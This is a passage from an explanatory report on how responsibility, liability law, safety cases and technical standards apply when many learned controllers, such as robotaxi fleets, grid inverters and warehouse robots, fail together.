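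| Chargers running | Does the but-for test blame each one? | Degree of responsibility of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 10 | no | 1/9 | 1/10 |

The shares can depend on how a firm divides up its equipment. Suppose the line trips at 20 kilowatts. Firm A runs one 20-kilowatt charger, while firms B and C run one 10-kilowatt charger each. Firm A's charger trips the line in four of the six possible orders, so its share is 2/3. If firm A replaces it with two 10-kilowatt chargers, each of the four identical chargers gets a share of 1/4, so firm A's total falls to 1/2 even though it draws the same power.

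An exact calculation also needs the outcome for every possible group of agents. Thirty agents form more than a billion groups, so engineers would have to estimate the shares from a sample of the orders in which agents could be added. They must also decide what an agent's absence means. A missing car could be replaced by an empty space or a human driver, and the shares may differ. In a jointly trained team, removing one member puts the others in situations that never occurred in training, so the result partly measures how badly they perform in unfamiliar conditions. The formula also doesn't account for duties, so a charger that broke a connection rule gets the same share as each of two that obeyed it.

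### The responsibility gap

Calculating each controller's share of a failure does not settle whether any person deserves blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". In his view, people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do. The maker of a machine that learns its own rules may be able to do neither, in which case blaming the maker would be unfair.

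Critics reply that designers and operators still choose to put an unpredictable machine into service, and choose its limits, tests and backup. On this view, they can be responsible for a foreseeable type of failure without foreseeing the exact failure. This reply is persuasive for most of the controllers studied so far, because their networks stay fixed after training and their makers can test them as often as they like. It is weaker when the harm comes from a combination of controllers that no one could test together because they belong to different firms.

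*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) considers AI agents with different owners, each of whom has only partial control and sees only part of the system. A failure can spread through well-behaved agents without a cause close enough to the harm for ordinary negligence law. Some harms are visible only in statistics, so no single victim can prove a claim. Lewis Hammond and colleagues' report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) separates failures of coordination from conflict and collusion. The distinction matters for accountability because agents that share a goal can fail without anyone having wanted the outcome, while agents in conflict may have done just what their owners wanted. The report also draws on research that extends degrees of responsibility to failed team plans.

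The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish warns of the opposite problem, in which someone who had little control gets the blame. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology's reputation as a car's crumple zone protects its passengers. In a robotaxi fleet, this could be the remote assistant who answered too late, even though the company decides how many assistants to employ and which questions its cars send them. In a grid control room, it could be the operator who had seconds to respond to a cascade that automatic equipment had started.

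### Product liability in the European Union

Two cases show how well a law handles joint failures. In one, cars from two firms collide at a junction because the firms' cars follow different rules about who goes first. In the other, stopped cars block a road without hitting anything.

The European Parliament and the Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 rules for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made that date one day earlier. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Earlier products stay under the old rules, although a later software update that substantially changes a product could bring it under the new ones.

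An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Several provisions matter for learned controllers:

- Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the device or in the cloud. A connected digital service, such as a live traffic feed, counts as a component if the manufacturer controls it.
- The manufacturer stays liable for defects that its updates introduce, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.
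- A manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. In law, this closes much of Matthias's gap.
- A court may treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This could help people harmed by different cars in a fleet of copies.
- Internet access is not part of the product, but a product that becomes unsafe when it loses its connection may be defective.

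The rules on proof also help claimants. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it must disclose, or if the product lacks logging equipment the law requires. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can contest each presumption.

For the collision, a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with the car. The Directive's example is a smart home. It is less clear whether this covers a rival's car on the same street, but meeting other automated cars is surely part of a car's foreseeable use. If both cars are defective, the victim can claim the full amount from either firm, and the firms then settle their shares under national law. A court could use a Shapley value to set those shares, though the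 Directive does not require it. If neither car is defective, the victim has no claim under the Directive and must rely on other national laws.

Either firm might argue that no one could have discovered the conflict in advance. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the firm knew. It would be weak if the firms could have tested their cars together in simulation, and stronger if one had kept its controller secret. Member states may remove the defence for certain products.

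Most of the harm from the blocked road falls outside the Directive, which covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. A driver who misses a day's pay or a shop that loses customers has only an economic loss. If a delayed ambulance makes a patient's condition worse, that is an injury, but the patient would still have to link it to a defect in the cars.

### Insurers and operators in Great Britain

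The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how each approved vehicle drives itself. PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing from a transport safety group, explains the other roles. A person who sits in the car ready to take over is the "user-in-charge", who answers for matters such as maintenance but not for how the car drives itself. If a vehicle can complete the whole journey alone, a licensed operator takes on these duties instead.

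This protects the user from being blamed for failures they couldn't control while the car is driving. The risk returns when the car prompts the user to take over, especially if several cars have already created a situation that no driver could resolve in time. Much of the Act still needs detailed regulations, and the government aims to implement it fully in 2027, according to Carrilho on the website Net Zero Compare.

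In Britain, a 2018 Act requires the insurer to pay civil claims when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, even if the vehicle was only part of the cause. A pedestrian injured in the junction collision would therefore not need to show which firm's priority rule was wrong, and the insurers could dispute that between themselves.

That remedy requires an accident, however, so it doesn't cover the blocked road. The law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* describes redress notices, which the government can issue when a regulated company breaks a requirement and road users suffer as a result. The harm can be as minor as "inconvenience" or "annoyance", so a traffic jam could qualify. But if two firms' fleets block each other while both meet their requirements, the government would have no basis for a notice.

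### Notices to driverless-car companies in California

California police could not easily ticket a driverless car. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees one break a traffic rule has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the manufacturer 72 hours to forward the officer's notice to the department, or 24 hours if the officer marks it urgent. A manufacturer that fails to do so may lose its permit.

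The notice carries no set penalty, and the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that it is unclear what the DMV will do after receiving one. Under the statute (FindLaw, *California Code, Vehicle Code*), a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest it.

A notice records one car, one place and one alleged violation. After the junction collision, an officer could issue a notice to each firm, but neither notice would have to describe the conflict between the two firms' rules. If a hundred cars block a district, each car would get a separate notice, even though they were all part of the same failure.

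Other regulatory powers are better suited to a fleet. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits on fleet size, location and speed. Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV's freeway ban also applied to Waymo's whole fleet, which the department called an "imminent hazard". These measures can prevent further harm, but they don't compensate anyone for a blocked road. Smith argues that emergency crews in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the industry.

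The state's records also cover collisions better than other incidents. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, each car must store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. The DMV can request data about other incidents, but this rule doesn't ensure that the data still exist. Thirty seconds would also be too short to show how a queue for remote assistance built up over an hour.

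Companies must now report cars that get stuck in a traffic lane, including how long each was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But a stop counts only if someone has to collect the car or drive it away, in person or remotely. Most of the long stops during the San Francisco blackout would not have counted, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. Companies must also report whether several cars from the same manufacturer were stuck at once, but the report has no equivalent entry for cars from two manufacturers that block each other.

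## Safety cases, technical standards and law

Liability rules determine who pays after a failure, but before a system enters service, its developer has to persuade a customer or a regulator that it is safe enough. Regulators of automated cars increasingly ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer breaks a main claim into smaller claims, explains why the main claim follows from them, and supports each one with evidence such as a proof or a test record. The developer also has to state the assumptions behind the argument. For a device that works in a group, the most important assumptions are usually about the other devices, but most technical standards cover one device at a time.

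### A safety case for warehouse robots

Suppose 100 robots run copies of one learned controller, and the warehouse owner wants to claim that no two robots collide at more than walking speed. To make this claim testable, let walking speed be 1.4 m/s and collision speed be the speed at which the two robots approach each other.

The simplest argument relies on limiting every robot to 0.7 m/s. Two robots that meet head-on then close at 1.4 m/s at most, so the claim holds whatever the learned controller does. The owner only needs evidence that every robot has a working speed limiter.

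That would make the warehouse slow, so suppose the owner adds one-way fast lanes where robots may drive at 2 m/s. If a robot stops dead in a fast lane, the one behind must slow from 2 to 1.4 m/s before it makes contact. Braking at 2 m/s², it needs

(2² − 1.4²) / (2 × 2) = 0.51 m

A robot moving at 2 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds travels 0.6 m before it starts to brake and another 0.51 m while braking. A shield that keeps robots 1.2 m apart therefore supports the claim that a robot can stop within that distance, with a margin of 9 cm.

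| Step in the argument | Evidence that could support it | Assumption about other robots |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the fast lanes, no robot exceeds 0.7 m/s | proof of the limiter's code; speed tests with full loads | every robot has a working limiter |
| In a fast lane, each robot stays 1.2 m behind the next | proof of the shield; braking trials; simulation with late sensor readings | the robot in front never reverses |
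| No robot drives the wrong way in a fast lane or cuts in too closely | model checking of the lane rules; fault injection in the map service | all robots use the same version of the map |
| These steps stay true in service | logs of speeds, gaps and shield interventions; new tests after updates | nobody adds a robot that lacks these safeguards |

Small errors can invalidate the argument. If the robot takes 0.5 seconds to react instead of 0.3, it hits the one in front at about 1.8 m/s. Trials alone may also provide too little evidence. By the rule of three, 1,000 emergency stops without a brake failure give an upper bound of 0.3% on the probability of failure per stop. If the fleet makes 100 such stops a day, that bound still allows about two brake failures a week, so the owner would also need evidence about the design of the brakes.

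The assumptions about other robots are harder to test. If the owner later buys another supplier's robot that drives at 2 m/s everywhere, it could meet one of the existing robots head-on at a closing speed of 2.7 m/s. No test of the existing robots would reveal this. The argument does not cover forklifts with human drivers, because its claim is only about collisions between robots.

The learned controller hardly appears in this safety case, so the owner can retrain it without repeating the proofs. But the case does not show that the robots will get any work done. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) describes a formally verified fallback controller that takes over when an aircraft must act to avoid a collision. The team found that a fallback and a main controller can interfere with each other and stop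 the vehicle from making progress, so they began to verify small neural networks directly. The warehouse owner would need a separate claim that the robots keep moving, and evidence for it would have to include the learned controller's behaviour.

### AMLAS and SACE

The University of York has published two methods for building such arguments. AMLAS, from 2021, covers a single component produced by machine learning. It has six stages:

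1. Define what the component does and which system hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component.
3. Show that the training and test data suit those requirements.
4. Justify how the developers trained the model.
5. Verify the model with evidence that the training team did not use.
6. Check that it still meets its requirements once it runs inside the real system.

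Each stage comes with a template for the matching part of the safety case. The method mainly suits models that learn from a fixed set of examples, such as pedestrian detectors. In reinforcement learning, the simulator generates the data as the policy changes, so developers must show that the simulator produces the situations that matter. In a jointly trained team, those situations also depend on the other controllers.

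SACE, from 2022, covers a complete autonomous system, and AMLAS can supply the part of the safety case about its learned components. Developers describe where the system will operate, identify hazardous scenarios and define how the system should stay safe in them. They also have to show what happens when the system leaves its intended operating conditions. For example, a blackout could do this to a robotaxi designed for working traffic lights.

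SACE can cover a group if the developers define the system as the whole fleet, including its control centre. If they define it as a single car, they may conclude that it is safe for the car to wait for help at a traffic light that has lost power. Neither method offers a procedure for combining the safety cases of two firms whose devices operate in the same space.

### Standards for one car

UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. It lists the topics a safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for driving performance. The case can include maintenance, infrastructure and remote staff, so a company could use the standard for an entire fleet, although the company largely decides what counts as part of the system.

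ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a sensor performs poorly in fog or a driver misuses a function. The older ISO 26262 covers electronic faults. Under ISO 21448, developers sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They try to make the known hazardous situations safe and to discover the unknown ones. This approach suits coordination failures, but developers normally apply it to the functions of one vehicle, so they would miss a problem such as an overloaded queue of remote requests.

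ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI components in road vehicles. It covers the component's data, training and safety argument, so its scope is even narrower than a single car.

### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. *The UN GTR for ADS* (AUTOCRYPT, 2026) describes two parallel texts. Countries can put Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into their own law, either with official approval or by letting manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Under UN Regulation No. 185, participating countries would recognise one another's approvals.

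Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice to the participating countries, dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), gives them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

The draft rules require manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, write a safety case and monitor their vehicles after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the drafts define a safety case by its claims, arguments and evidence. According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these elements than on fixed tests with pass marks. This approach lets assessors evaluate systems that are too complex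 for a short list of tests, but the result depends heavily on what they think to ask.

Two parts of the text matter for fleets. The first requires automated cars not to disrupt traffic unreasonably. A British proposal for the accompanying guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), treats slowing for a traffic light or waiting at an unprotected turn as normal, even if other drivers have to adjust. By the same reasoning, a car that waits at a junction where the traffic lights have failed could meet this requirement. It is less clear how an assessor should judge hundreds of cars that each wait for a good reason.

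The draft of Regulation No. 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). That proposal asks for the next version to define remote monitoring, remote intervention and remote assistance, the service that Waymo's cars overloaded in San Francisco.

In November 2026, China, the European Union, the United States and four other parties proposed a second phase of work on revisions, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to the unofficial guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026).

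### China's mandatory standard

China issued its first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 driving systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The standard requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver and sets out when and how a car must perform a manoeuvre to reduce risk (Internet Info Agency, *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2026). Assessors review the manufacturer's safety organisation and safety documents, and outside laboratories then run confirmatory tests. Manufacturers must also manage safety after the cars are on the road (Cheng, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

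The version completed on 16 June, eleven weeks after the Wuhan stoppage, addressed the stoppage's apparent cause. According to 凤凰网科技's July column on the stoppage, if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car must carry out a reasonable strategy using its own systems and can't leave the problem to remote staff. TechNode reports that the published standard also covers remote assistance.

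This rule makes each car less dependent on a shared service, which removes a common cause of failure. But a strategy that works for one disconnected car may fail for 100 on the same ring road. If they all head for the nearest safe place to stop, the first few may fill it and the rest may queue in the traffic lane.

### Type approval in the European Union

The EU approves automated driving systems by vehicle type. Under the European Commission's 2022 rules, manufacturers must have a safety management system and must document that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life. Driverless vehicles have been allowed on the market only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations per type each year across the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opened the way to unlimited numbers, but only for automated valet parking,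 in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h.

A car park full of such cars resembles the junction example, since many cars running the same software may meet in narrow lanes. One required test checks whether a single approved car respects the right of way when another vehicle reaches a junction at about the same time. The listed tests do not include a full car park of such cars, but the authority can request additional scenarios. It has a reason to request this one because the rules also require the parking function to avoid harming traffic flow.

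### Inverters and other grid equipment

IEEE 1547, last fully revised in 2018, sets requirements for small generators on local grids in North America. Inverters must stay connected through specified disturbances and be able to regulate voltage, for example with a droop curve. The grid company chooses the control mode and its settings. A neural network that set reactive power freely would therefore need the company's agreement, while one that only adjusted the droop curve within permitted limits would fit the standard more easily.

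Laboratories test inverters individually under this standard, but some of its rules are designed for groups. For example, small installations may wait a random time before reconnecting after an outage, so that thousands don't return at the same moment. Such a rule is simple to add to a learned controller, provided the delay is implemented outside the neural network, where training can't remove it.

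IEEE 2800, from 2022, covers large solar, wind and battery plants on the transmission grid. It applies to the plant as a whole, which may contain hundreds of inverters. Plants must stay connected through several voltage dips in a row and generally keep supplying current during a dip. These requirements address problems like those during the Californian fires. Both IEEE standards are voluntary until a regulator or grid company adopts them, and neither applies to data centres that only draw power.

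Grid operators study whether many plants are stable together, using models from the plant owners. For a learned controller, the operator would need the trained network or an accurate model of its behaviour, updated after each retraining. The manufacturer may be reluctant to share either.

Official guidance on AI in control rooms is more general. NERC's 2024 white paper on machine learning in real-time grid operations is mainly about tools that support human operators. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries issued principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep humans responsible for decisions, test AI before connecting it to live equipment and make sure the plant can fall back to a safe state without it. This advice is useful for a single plant, but it doesn't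 cover how to test whether the fallbacks of many plants would disturb the grid if they all started together, as the data centres' backup systems did in Virginia.

### Factory and warehouse robots

Part 1 of ISO 10218:2025 covers the industrial robot as a product, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the cell where one or more robots work. Whoever assembles the cell must assess its risks as a whole. For four robots that weld one car body, these include collisions between the robots and the danger to a worker who enters while one robot is stopped and another is moving. Part 2 therefore comes closer to covering a group of machines than most vehicle standards do.

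The cell has a fence and an owner, so someone can list everything that moves inside it. A warehouse floor with hundreds of mobile robots is less contained. Driverless industrial trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4, which relies on measures such as detecting people and limiting speed. Under both standards, safety functions must meet strict reliability requirements. It is difficult to show that a large neural network meets them, so designers usually let the network choose routes or movements and leave emergency stops to simpler equipment. The warehouse safety case above divides the work this way.

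### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest ordinary requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity or in the management and operation of road traffic. Providers must manage risks, keep logs, document the system and enable human oversight. An amending law published on 24 July 2026 (ERTICO, *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, 2026) postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The new date applies to critical infrastructure, among other areas (DLA Piper). For AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products, the deadline is 2 August 2028 (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*).

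Whether a learned controller counts as a "safety component" depends partly on its intended purpose. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended only for purposes such as automation, efficiency or better performance. A network that adjusts inverters to reduce power losses could therefore fall outside the definition, while a learned shield that keeps voltages within safe limits could fall inside it. Learned speed-limit signs like those on I-24 would probably count if a European road authority used them, because one of their main purposes is to warn drivers about queues.

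This classification fits coordination failures poorly. Ten thousand efficiency controllers that all respond to the same price could disturb a grid, even though no provider intended any of them to have a safety function. The Act's original definition also included components whose failure endangers people or property, but the controllers could cause such a disturbance without any of them failing.

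The AI Act places vehicles, including automated cars, among products that already have detailed sector laws, and it mostly does not apply to them directly. The European Parliament and Council expect those laws to adopt equivalent requirements over time. This avoids two approvals for one car, but different authorities may examine systems that interact. For example, a learned traffic-signal system could be high-risk under the AI Act, while the cars that respond to it go through type approval. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles, the 2026 amendments also aim to prevent overlapping rules for machinery, which includes many robots.

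### Whether a fleet needs its own proof

One view is that existing standards are enough if companies apply them to the whole system. Nothing in UL 4600 or SACE prevents a company from defining its system as 3,000 cars, 70 remote assistants, the mobile network and the depots. A hazard analysis of that system should cover the case where every car requests help at once, and a simple queue calculation would reveal the backlog. On this view, the events in San Francisco showed a need to apply existing methods better. A separate fleet standard could even do harm if it led companies to stop looking for fleet hazards when applying the existing standards.

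Koopman argued after the blackout that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Smith and the law professor Matt Wansley have called for emergency planning that covers:

- drastic changes in the driving environment;
- loss of communications;
- too many requests for remote assistants and recovery crews;
- roads blocked by automated vehicles;
- a population that depends on automated vehicles to get around.

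The last item is outside the scope of any vehicle standard. If most residents of a district no longer own cars, a fleet that stops safely during a wildfire leaves them without a way out. In late 2024, a US government advisory committee on transport, since disbanded, also recommended emergency plans and an analysis of how a loss of skills or labour would affect evacuations. Smith wants local officials to take part, because they often know the most about such emergencies and have the least authority over the companies.

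The methods in existing standards seem adequate for a fleet with one operator. But a company can satisfy most of the rules above without applying those methods to a whole fleet, because authorities usually approve a type of vehicle, and the number on the road can change afterwards. When several fleets share a city, no company can write the whole safety argument. For example, each company can prove that its cars will leave a blocked district by the nearest main road, but together the fleets can fill that road. Someone with access to all the companies' plans, probably the city or the state, would have to check them jointly.

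Some local rules already require staffing to grow with the fleet. Shanghai's measures, in force since 30 October 2026, require a test operator to send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. They also require one remote safety officer per car by default, or one for every three with approval, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Suppose every car asks for help at once and each answer takes two minutes. With one officer for three cars, the last car gets its answer after six minutes. With one person for 43 cars, roughly Waymo's ratio in March 2026, it waits 86 minutes. The jobs differ, because Waymo's assistants answer occasional questions and do not supervise particular cars. Even at one officer for three cars, a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 officers on duty, and their cost would remove much of the economic reason for driverless cars. A company that could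 show that its cars rarely need help in a blackout would have a good argument for employing fewer officers.

### Staged deployment, monitoring and updates

Regulators can limit the harm from unknown problems by letting a fleet grow in steps. The EU's registration limit has this effect, although it applies per vehicle type each year and doesn't restrict how many cars operate in one city. At each step, the operator can compare the fleet's behaviour with the safety case before adding more cars. This works well for problems that appear gradually, such as congestion at depots, but less well for rare events that affect many cars together, because a fleet may double several times between large blackouts. Operators can partly make up for this by rehearsing such events, for example by disconnecting many cars at once on a closed site.

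Monitoring is most useful when it tests particular claims in the safety case. UL 4600 calls the measurements used for this safety performance indicators. In the warehouse, one indicator would count how often a robot in a fast lane comes within 1.2 m of the next robot. Each occurrence shows that a step in the safety argument is false, even if nobody is hurt. For robotaxis, a fleet-level indicator could be the largest number of cars waiting for help at the same time.

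Updates also need to be assessed for their effect on the whole fleet. Companies often release new software to a few cars first. Suppose an update makes cars request help at dark traffic signals twice as often. If 5% of the fleet receives it, total requests rise by only 5%, and the assistants may not notice, but requests double once every car has it. The company would have to measure requests per updated car and calculate the effect on the full fleet before updating the rest.

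A partial release also mixes two versions of the controller, so members of a jointly trained team may have to work with controllers they never trained with. For such teams, it can be safer to test the old and new versions together in simulation and then update every device during a planned stop, although a faulty update would then affect every device.

The law already requires checks after some changes. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that China's mandatory rules for managing vehicle software updates have applied to newly submitted vehicle types since July 2026. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, except for changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment. These duties begin when a provider changes its own system. If another firm retrains its cars or a street gains 50 new inverters,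 an assumption in the provider's safety case may no longer hold, even though its own software is unchanged. The provider could list such outside changes in the safety case and commit to reviewing the case when one occurs, but it would need other firms or the grid company to report them.
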